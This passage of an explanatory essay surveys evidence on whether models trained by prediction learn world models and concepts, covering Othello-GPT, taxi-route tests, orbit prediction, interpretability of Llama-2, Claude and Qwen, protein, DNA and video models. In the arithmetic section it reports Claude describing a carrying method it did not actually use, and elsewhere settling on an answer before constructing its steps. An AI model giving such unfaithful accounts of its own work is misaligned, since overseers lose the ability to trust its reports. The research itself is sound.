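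Researchers who traced Othello-GPT's circuits in 2024 found that it appears to work out the board by combining many local rules. A person would update the position after every move, but the network has only eight layers for a game of up to 60 moves, so it cannot carry out that many updates one after another. One neuron, for example, responds when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the network's reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule applies only to those squares. It is wrong when B4 or C4 is really "mine", and later layers have to correct the mistake. Hundreds of other neurons each recognise, almost perfectly, a group of patterns that make one particular move legal.

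The researchers couldn't rule out a compact algorithm running alongside these rules. If their account is right, the board is a real internal variable that affects the forecasts, but the network computes it with a patchwork of rules. Unlike a short program for Othello, these rules can be almost perfect on games like those in training and still fail on positions they don't cover.

### Two routes to the same corner

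Predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a model has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 will propose a legal move in more than 99% of states.

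They therefore look further ahead than one token. Let *A*(*s*) be the set of continuations that a model accepts after the history *s*, meaning that it gives every token in them a probability above 1%. Two histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations:

$$\text{state}(s_1) = \text{state}(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; A(s_1) = A(s_2)$$

Their compression score is the share of such pairs for which the test finds no discrepancy. A related test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that distinguish them.

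They applied the tests to taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" and "north". The true world is a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, which the networks never saw. The three training sets were shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the length of each street, and random walks. The networks had to find routes between new pairs of places. In the detour test, the experimenters sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and let it continue.

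| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, street lengths varied | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

All three networks chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time on ordinary routes, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could read the current intersection from that network's activations 91% of the time. But when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, its success rate fell from 99% to 69%. A journey of 40 turns would have a 33% chance of at least one detour, which suggests that a single detour was often enough to make the network fail.

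Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, but they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with mistakes added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes don't explain the strange streets.

The contrast between the training sets matters most for the question of what prediction can teach. A network trained only on shortest routes has never seen a wrong turn, so its training didn't constrain what it does after a detour. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes could fail the detour test. It would also do badly on part of the companion test, because it would give almost no probability to legal but roundabout turns. The low compression score is harder to explain this way, because two drivers at the same corner with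 the same destination have the same shortest remaining route.

Variety in the training data seems to have helped more than quantity. The second training set had ten times as many routes as the first, and its network was far larger, but the results were no better. The Othello results are similar, though the amount of data also differed greatly there. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as it was forced into a detour.

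Some of the remaining incoherence comes from too little training. Teoh and colleagues found that performance was still improving after one pass through the random walks, the amount used in the original study. After six passes, an ordinary next-token model had a compression score of 0.65, compared with 0.50 before, and completed 85% of routes when 75% of its turns were detours, compared with 74%. A correct map would score 1.00 and 100%.

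### Kepler without Newton

A model might track a state well enough for its own forecasts without representing it in a form that helps with anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses and could predict them accurately, while Isaac Newton explained them by a force that also accounts for many other things. The researchers tested whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's force.

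The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its forecasts had an R² above 0.9999, even for systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training examples, it predicted the forces poorly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 systems and searched for a formula relating the predicted force to the masses and the distance. The correct law is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², but the search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

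When a sun is far heavier than its planets, a planet's orbit barely depends on the planet's own mass, so that mass is hard to infer from a record of positions. This made the test harder than it looks, because the force the network had to output is proportional to the planet's mass. It doesn't explain all the errors, since the distance can be worked out from the positions and most of the formulas got that wrong too.

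Vafa and colleagues also applied a more general test called an inductive bias probe. They fine-tuned a network on many small, made-up tasks whose answers depended only on the true state, then checked whether its answers on new inputs also depended only on the state. In Othello, each task assigned a random 0 or 1 to every board, so two games that reach the same board should get the same answer. Pretraining made this more likely in four of the five kinds of network they tried. Mamba's score rose from 0.30 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect, while the transformer's stayed at about 0.70.

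This is compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT because the two experiments measure different things. The edits show that the board is present in the activations and affects the next move. Fine-tuning can use anything in the activations, including the order of the moves, and the board may not be the most prominent feature. The networks were also more likely to give the same answer for different boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, it often made mistakes that left the legal moves unchanged. It had kept "enough of" the board for the task it had learned. That falls short of a full concept because it doesn't carry over well to other tasks.

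### A reply about encoding and memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the orbit study, begins with the encoding. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and the tokens for neighbouring positions started out no more related than any other two. Training only partly corrected this. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token representations with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. A network needs accurate positions for two bodies to work out the distance between them and, from that, the force.

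To remedy this, Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as plain numbers and added random noise to the past positions during training. Without the noise, the network's small errors built up over long forecasts until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Training with noise helped the network cope with imperfect inputs, and with a suitable amount of it, the network forecast orbits better than the token version did.

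The network still didn't represent the force precisely. When it was given 100 past positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 and the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998, so the network had learned Kepler's solution. The force became readable with an R² of 0.999 only when the researchers restricted the network to the last two positions, which made the readings of the ellipse worse. Two positions are enough in Newton's mechanics because, over a short time step, they determine the planet's position and velocity.

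The network with the longer memory predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many noisy points is more reliable than a force calculated from two. The prediction loss therefore favoured Kepler's ellipses, and a network learned Newton's force law only when its memory was restricted. This fits the theory, since the simulated planets in both studies didn't pull on each other and an ellipse was enough to predict their motion.

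In their reply, Liu and colleagues explain much of the earlier failure but don't overturn the result. They used a simpler set of orbits and relied on probes. They didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so they haven't shown that their Newtonian network would apply the force to a new task. They also knew which law they were looking for when they chose a memory of two steps.

### Changing the objective or the network

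If plain next-token prediction allows incoherent states, a different objective might discourage them. During training, Teoh and colleagues add a small second network that must predict the transformer's next final-layer state from its current one and the next token. If it succeeds, the current state and the coming tokens determine every later state, and therefore every later forecast, so the current state must be a belief state.

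On the random taxi walks, this latent prediction raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under heavy detours from 85% to 95%. The network's states also used about a third as many effective dimensions. On the star-shaped graphs where ordinary next-token training fails, the network found the right path almost every time.

A simpler alternative is multi-token prediction, which trains the network to predict several future tokens at once. In the same comparison, it did equally well on detours but no better than ordinary training on compression. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, explain why it can both help and do harm. Histories that lead to the same later token receive similar corrections, which pulls their internal states together. But the corrections don't depend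 on the steps in between. For example, a small linear model was trained to predict two steps ahead on data containing only the paths A→C→E and B→D→E. Because D leads to E, as C does, the model also strengthened the link from A to D, which never occurs in the data.

Their remedy is to pull each long-range prediction towards the internal state that the network reaches after reading the real intermediate tokens. This reduced the probability of illegal shortcuts compared with ordinary multi-token prediction. On the shortest taxi routes, compression rose from 0.108 with next-token training to 0.143, and the share of valid routes with 1% detours rose from 69% to 73%. Training on random walks instead of shortest routes made a much larger difference, raising the same two measures from 0.10 to 0.50 and from 69% to 99%. Zhong and colleagues trained for 30 passes through the data, so the shortest routes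 themselves, rather than too little training, seem to be the main limit.

Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, set a stricter standard: the learned rules must be good enough for planning. STRIPS is a classical way of describing actions. Each action has preconditions, facts that it makes true and facts that it makes false. Stacking block A on block B, for instance, requires that the gripper holds A and that B is clear, and afterwards B is no longer clear. Whether an action is possible depends, for each precondition, on the most recent action that affected it. One of their transformers therefore uses "stick-breaking" attention, in which the weight that position *i* gives to an earlier position *j* is

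$$w(i,j) = S(i,j)\prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1}\big(1-S(i,k)\big)$$

Here *S*(*i*, *j*) is between 0 and 1 and measures how relevant *j* is to *i*. A highly relevant later action brings the weights of everything before it close to zero.

The researchers trained on sequences of up to 50 domain actions in most of the five planning domains and tested on sequences up to four times as long. In the larger block-stacking task, the stick-breaking transformer judged every action correctly in 99.8% of the test sequences, compared with 24% and 36% for two transformers with standard attention. The researchers then read the facts from the networks after each action and worked out the preconditions and effects by majority vote. An ordinary planning program using rules taken from the short sequences solved at least 98% of new problems in every domain, even when the rules came from the standard transformers.

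So the standard networks had learned enough for the correct rules to be extracted from them, but they couldn't apply those rules reliably over longer sequences. The extraction worked partly because the method already assumed that the world consists of facts and actions that change them. The training also went beyond self-supervised prediction. It labelled each action as possible or impossible, and extra actions gave information about the facts at the start and end of a sequence.

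### From small worlds to language models

Improvements in a small artificial world may not carry over to natural text. Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. Latent prediction raised the average score on standard tests only from 58.8% to 59.2%, and it made next-token prediction slightly worse. They suggest that larger models may be needed to show a bigger benefit.

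The same checks are also difficult to run on a large model, because few of its tasks have a fully known set of states. The 2024 taxi study includes one that does, a puzzle about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it usually accepted different further clues in the two cases, giving it a compression score of only 0.21. GPT-4 had been fine-tuned, so this result can't be attributed to pretraining alone, and today's models are far more capable.

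Text environments are closer to the data language models are trained on, and a program can still check their state. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to simulate five such environments. The model predicts the text that the environment would return, given the history and an agent's action. With enough training, the models simulated changes in the environments coherently, and performance improved predictably with more data and larger models.

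Checking actions with a simulator also improved GPT-4o's results by 5.5% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and starting reinforcement learning from a simulator brought a 15% gain in SciWorld, a text world of science experiments. These gains are better evidence of a usable world model than accurate forecasts alone, because an agent has to choose among actions whose results it hasn't seen. The gains depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the possible behaviour the training data covered. Coverage also mattered in Manhattan, where a model trained on random walks learned a better map than one trained on efficient taxi rides.

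## What is found inside large language models

Researchers can't check a large language model as thoroughly as a model trained on Othello games, but they can test it on individual facts, such as where a city lies or when a novelist died. They look for these facts inside the model by training probes on its activations, splitting the activations into smaller parts, or changing something inside the model and seeing how the output changes.

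### What each method can show

A probe can find only a variable the researcher chose in advance. A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Splitting up the activations can reveal variables that nobody thought to look for. The obvious parts to examine are neurons, units that each output a single number, but many of them seem to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. To undo the mixing, researchers train a second network to rewrite the activations *x* as a sum:

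$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each *d*ᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is its strength on the input *x*. The second network learns to keep nearly all the strengths at zero, so only a few features account for each input. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

The method produces a list of candidate features. Their labels are guesses, their sum leaves out part of the activations, and the method can extract plausible features even from a network with random weights. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) reports that early enthusiasm had faded by 2025. Different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

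Changing a feature inside the model, like editing Othello-GPT's board, shows whether the feature affects the output, at least on that input. The result can still be misleading, because a large enough change can force an output that the feature would not normally produce.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama-2 models. They used the base versions, so fine-tuning can't explain what they found. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. They then trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each figure's year of death. For the largest model, the R² was 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City, many of which are obscure.

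A probe could produce such a map without the model having one. If the activations encode only that a place is in France, the probe can learn where France is from its training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withheld one country at a time from the training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. This error averaged 7% normally and 16% for places in a withheld country, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe tended to put the withheld country in the right direction but the wrong spot. They called this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

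They also found individual neurons that track dates or places. In one experiment, they fixed a date neuron in the smallest model at different values while the model completed a sentence saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19". Changing this one neuron could change the predicted decade in all three cases. Switching off a location neuron made some geographical predictions much worse. In a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the loss on the word "Europe" rose by 1.97, which means the word became about seven times less probable if the loss is measured in natural-logarithm units. This effect was among the largest in a big sample of Wikipedia text, so it is not typical, but it shows that the model uses some of this information.

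### How much comes from word associations

Places in the same region tend to appear near similar words, which could be enough for a probe to recover a rough map. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested this by running the same probes on word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words appear near a given word. A word's vector is the same in every sentence. For names of several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors. He also tried vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places or people with the same name. The table compares them on the places and people that have an article vector.

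| Input to the probe | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error in location | Correlation with latitude within countries | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The language model is clearly better at locating places, but the high R² is less impressive than it looks, because guessing the average position of the places in the right country already reaches 0.96. When Barenholtz withheld whole continents, the probes did worse on every kind of input than always guessing the withheld continent's average position.

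Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear function of the country could predict. A new probe on the remainder could no longer place anything on a world map, but its predictions still correlated with latitude within countries at about 0.55. The activations therefore seem to encode which country a place is in well, and where it is within that country less precisely.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains how such maps could arise. How often two place names or two dates appear together in text depends mostly on how far apart they are. Months repeat every year, so December is as close to January as February is. A compressed summary of these frequencies arranges the months in a circle and historical dates along a curve. The proof covers word vectors, but the predictions also hold in large language models. *Probing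 for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looked for such shapes directly and found them for release dates and US locations in Llama-2-7B.

These results are compatible with the idea that prediction teaches concepts. The Wikipedia vectors came from a simple form of self-supervised learning, in which a program adjusts each article's vector to predict the words around links to it. But Barenholtz's results undermine the inference from a good probe score to an elaborate world model. The same caution applies to probes for emotion. Using averaged word vectors, he matched stories to the right one of 12 emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, although the writer had been told not to name the emotion. Emotion probes that work equally well on base and fine-tuned models may therefore be detecting little more than vocabulary.

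### From Dallas to Austin

A model that has learned where Dallas is might use that fact to infer others. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model already fine-tuned for public use. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". It could have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

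Their method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), describe in detail, replaces the model's neurons with 30 million learned features that approximately reproduce their effects. The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers ran the sentence through the replacement model and grouped the active features by meaning. The groups included "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".
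2. They estimated how strongly each group activated the others. "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "capital" activated "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both contributed to "say Austin".
3. They returned to the original model and suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it gave answers that were not capitals.
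4. They ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then they went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed "Texas" and activated the California features. The model answered "Sacramento".

The text still said Dallas in the last step, so the change in the answer came from the model's internal state. The suppression results help show that the model handled the state and the request for a capital separately, so the California features weren't simply forcing the word "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin also operated alongside the two-step route, so "Texas" was a real intermediate step but not the only influence on the answer.

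The result doesn't seem to depend on the particular method used to split the model into features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same chain from city to state to capital using ordinary neurons, and changing those neurons could steer the answer.

### Rhymes and languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise the second line and look for a rhyme at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", taken from another poem, the probabilities for the last word changed, but only if they made the edit at the line break.

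Next-token prediction can reward this kind of preparation. A transformer's prediction for a later token draws on activations at earlier positions, so training to predict the last word of a line also adjusts what the model computes at the line break. The star-shaped graphs showed that training doesn't always produce such preparation. Even in Claude, the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, although the features they used may have missed some.

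Comparing languages gives the clearest evidence that a model can reuse a concept. Willison (2025), summarising the work, notes that a model uses similar circuits when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and separate features represented the language itself. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. A model that had learned each language as a separate set of word patterns would not have done this.

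These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Their examples show that a language model can contain such concepts, but not how much of its behaviour depends on them.

### The same output from a worse representation

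*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network may perform well even though its concepts are badly organised. The paper calls a representation "fractured" if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms. For example, a model might do arithmetic one way for physics and another way for calculus, so an improvement in one wouldn't help with the other. A representation is "entangled" if things that should be independent affect each other.

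Their evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and outputting its colour. One network that drew a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose images they liked and a program bred variations on them. The researchers then used ordinary gradient descent, the method of small weight changes behind most modern AI, to train another network to draw the same skull. Because the only inputs are pixel coordinates, the researchers could draw every hidden neuron's response as an image and compare the two networks completely.

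The two networks gave the same output for every possible input, so no test of performance could have distinguished them, but their internal structure differed greatly. The bred network built the skull from orderly parts, while the trained network used a jumble of fragments. Changing the bred network's weights varied the image in meaningful ways, but changing the trained network's weights tended to spoil it.

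This proves that good outputs don't guarantee good representations, but it is weak evidence about language models. Training a network to draw one skull puts little pressure on it to organise its parts for reuse. A language model is trained on the same concept in thousands of contexts and has limited capacity to handle each separately. Some small transformers also seem biased towards orderly representations, including those that kept five hidden processes separate even when this made prediction worse. Kumar and colleagues accept that gradient descent doesn't necessarily produce fracture, and suggest that training towards a single fixed objective may be part of the cause.

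To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one set of features to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out that it ended in 5. But when asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one, which was not how it had calculated the answer. This makes sense for a system trained on text, because schoolbooks contain many explanations of carrying, while getting sums right only requires some method that works. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes another maths example, in which Claude settled on the final number first and then found steps that led to it.

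Lindsey and colleagues found that the model's features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were also active when it worked out the year of a journal volume. So the model reused part of its unusual method of adding in another task, though it hadn't learned to explain that method.

### Neurons with one main job

Until recently, most researchers thought individual neurons were too muddled to study directly. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped establish the earlier view.

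In many recent language models, a neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats these two "poles" separately. From a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks most of the apparent muddle arises because a neuron's job spreads to neighbouring cases during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), a news report on the essay, he reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as detecting a pointed, V-shaped outline, which would also explain why it responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames.

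Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses to include. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, according to IBTimes UK. He also worries that a neuron might do something quite different in combination with others, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that 1.7% and 90% aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison is with Cammarata's current estimate for the same model, which is that about 70% of neurons have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500.

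In a technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons can predict what activates them. AI agents wrote the descriptions for neurons in another Qwen model. A second AI, given only a neuron's description, distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions work best for strong activations, which the researchers argue matter most because switching off the weakest 92% of activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

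In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons do to the output as well as what activates them. An active neuron adds its own fixed direction to the model's activations, scaled by how strongly the neuron is active. Together, these contributions form a sum like the sum of features above, but the directions are already in the model, so no second network has to learn them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

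One of their examples shows that a neuron can be clean without representing a concept in the everyday sense. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is about who wrote the Gospel of John. The subjects are unrelated, and the neuron only helps produce the word "John", so it isn't evidence of what the model has learned about either subject.

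A model whose neurons each have one job could still have the fracture that Kumar and colleagues describe. For example, dozens of neurons could each handle addition in a different setting. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. The neuron work makes it more likely that concepts are readable in the model's own parts, without a learned decomposition. It is weaker evidence about whether the model reuses one mechanism for the same concept everywhere.

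### Which concepts came from prediction

The circuit studies meet the tests of a concept better than the place and date probes do. The representation of "Texas" was readable and affected the answer, and features taken from one sentence worked in another. The features for opposites also worked across languages. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned from fine-tuning as well as prediction, so these results can't show which stage produced the concepts. The same problem affects much of the neuron work, since Qwen3-32B and the Llama model with the "John" neuron are also fine-tuned.

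The evidence from base models is more modest but easier to attribute to text prediction. The date neuron in Llama-2 responds to both artworks and historical figures, and changing it changes the model's predictions, so it meets all three tests to some extent. Cammarata finds most of the sampled neurons readable in GPT-2 XL, which also learned only by predicting text.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with their base versions neuron by neuron, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. The fine-tuned models had learned narrow behaviours, such as responding to a hidden trigger, so the result may not extend to the much longer training of a commercial assistant. Repeating the swap from Texas to California on a base model and on the assistant made from it would test more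 directly where two-step inference comes from.

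## Models of video, proteins and DNA, where there is little or no behaviour to copy

Proteins, genomes and videos of falling balls contain no behaviour to copy, so any concepts in a model trained on them came from prediction, whereas a sceptic could attribute a language model's skills to imitation of the people who wrote its training text. Such a model may still have learned only surface patterns, since a protein database, for example, has those too.

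### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which can be written as a string of text with one letter for each of the 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. In *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning to 250 million protein sequences* (2021), Rives, Meier and colleagues trained transformers called ESM to fill in hidden letters in these strings. The training data did not include the proteins' shapes or functions.

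A protein's shape helps predict its amino acids because those that are far apart in the chain may touch once it has folded. A mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to match, so over millions of years the two positions vary together. A model that tracks which positions touch can use the amino acid at one to predict the amino acid at the other.

ESM's vectors for the amino acids grouped them by chemical properties, such as whether they repel water. Linear probes on its activations could also predict whether a stretch of chain forms a spiral or a flat strand. In a follow-up, *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners* (2020), Rao, Meier and colleagues predicted which positions in the chain touch from a weighted sum of the model's attention patterns. They needed only 20 proteins of known structure to fit the weights, so the probe itself is unlikely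 to have learned how proteins fold.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, split the activations of a later model, ESM-2, into features, as researchers had done with language models. They compared the features with expert annotations in a protein database. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched known biological concepts, including binding sites and recurring structural motifs, compared with at most 46 individual neurons. They also tested a feature for collagen, in which every third amino acid is glycine. Strengthening the feature at one position raised the predicted probability of glycine at later positions in the pattern, so the model was using the feature.

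What ESM-2 learned about folding seems less general than this might suggest. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) started from the observation that structure predictors built on protein language models gave physically impossible shapes for variants of natural proteins. They then hid most of a sequence from ESM-2 and found that it could still recover a contact between two positions if the short stretches around both were left visible. They conclude that ESM-2 stores pairs of motifs that tend to touch, rather than the physics of folding. Othello-GPT's representation of the board was similarly based on many local rules. ESM-2 learned real contacts without labels, but what it learned may not extend to proteins that evolution never produced.

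### Genomes

Evo 2 applies next-token prediction to DNA, with its four letters as tokens. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The largest version has 40 billion weights and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other life.

Cells read the protein-coding parts of DNA in groups of three letters, and several groups can stand for the same amino acid. Changing one letter may therefore leave the protein the same, while deleting one shifts all the later groups and usually ruins the protein. Evo 2's probabilities fall much more for such deletions than for changes that leave the protein the same. They also help to distinguish harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, although the model never received labels for which variants were harmful.

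Features in Evo 2 mark the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, the sites where regulatory proteins attach, and stretches of viral DNA in bacterial genomes. The researchers checked these features against existing annotations, and the ones for gene structure also worked on woolly mammoth DNA. Matching annotations is weaker evidence than changing a feature and observing the effect on the output, as Simon and Zou did with collagen.

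Genomes contain sequences that survived, so Evo 2 learns what evolution tends to keep, and a mutation to which it assigns a low probability is not always harmful. But no expert chose those sequences to solve a task. When a biologist uses the model's probabilities to judge a mutation, they are using a skill that nobody demonstrated to the model.

### What to predict in a video

Proteins and DNA can be written as sequences of discrete letters, so a model can give each possible letter a probability, as it does with text. Giving each possible frame of video a probability isn't practical, because even a small frame of 256 × 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 196,608 numbers.

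One solution is to predict the pixels anyway. A model that must give a single answer tends to produce a blurred average of the possible futures. Video generators avoid the blur by sampling one possible future, usually in a compressed form that a separate network turns back into pixels. They still have to draw every leaf on a tree, even when its movement can't be predicted.

Latent prediction can omit details such as the leaves on a tree, because its target is a learned representation. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta trained only by latent prediction. The representation may also omit something important. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* accepts that perfect pixels shouldn't be the final aim, but recommends reconstructing them to check what a representation has lost.

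LeCun presents latent prediction as an alternative to the token prediction of language models, but the two can also be seen as opposite ends of a range. On this view, a language model is a world model whose state is the text so far and whose only action is to add a token. Multi-token prediction and the next-state training of Teoh and colleagues lie in between, as does *LLM-JEPA*, which adds latent prediction to the training of language models and improves their results on several datasets. Moving away from token prediction has a drawback, because text supplies a vast number of ready-made tokens and transformers handle them well. Data is scarcest for models that have to learn the effects of actions, since online videos rarely come with a record of the actions taken.

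### How latent prediction can collapse

V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe in detail, learns as follows:

1. The training program cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 × 16 pixels and two frames long, and removes some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks, *x*, into vectors.
3. A second copy of the encoder, the target encoder, turns the complete clip, *y*, into vectors.
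4. A third network, the predictor, receives the encoder's vectors and the positions of the missing blocks. It outputs a guess at the target encoder's vectors for those blocks.
5. The program measures the distance between the guess and the target, and adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

The loss for the hidden blocks is

$$\big\|\,P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big)\big\|_1$$

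where *P* is the predictor, *E* the encoder and Δ the positions of the missing blocks.

This loss has a trivial solution, which researchers call collapse. If both encoders gave the same vector for every video, the predictor could reach zero loss, but the vectors would contain no information about the videos. Collapse can't happen in ordinary token prediction, where the data fix the targets, but it can in latent prediction, because the system produces its own targets and training could lower the loss by making them easier to predict.

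V-JEPA 2 has two safeguards against collapse. The "sg" in the formula stands for "stop-gradient", which means the program never adjusts the target encoder to reduce the loss. Instead, the target encoder's weights slowly follow the main encoder's, as a running average. These safeguards make collapse unlikely but don't rule it out, because a collapsed network would still have zero loss.

*LeJEPA* (2025) replaces them with a second term in the loss, which pushes the vectors towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. Identical vectors would score badly on this term because they have no spread. The paper proves that this distribution minimises the worst-case error on later tasks. But *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) shows that training doesn't reach this distribution and that the distribution conflicts with the prediction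 term. With a looser requirement, Das and Chaudhari matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image dataset in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

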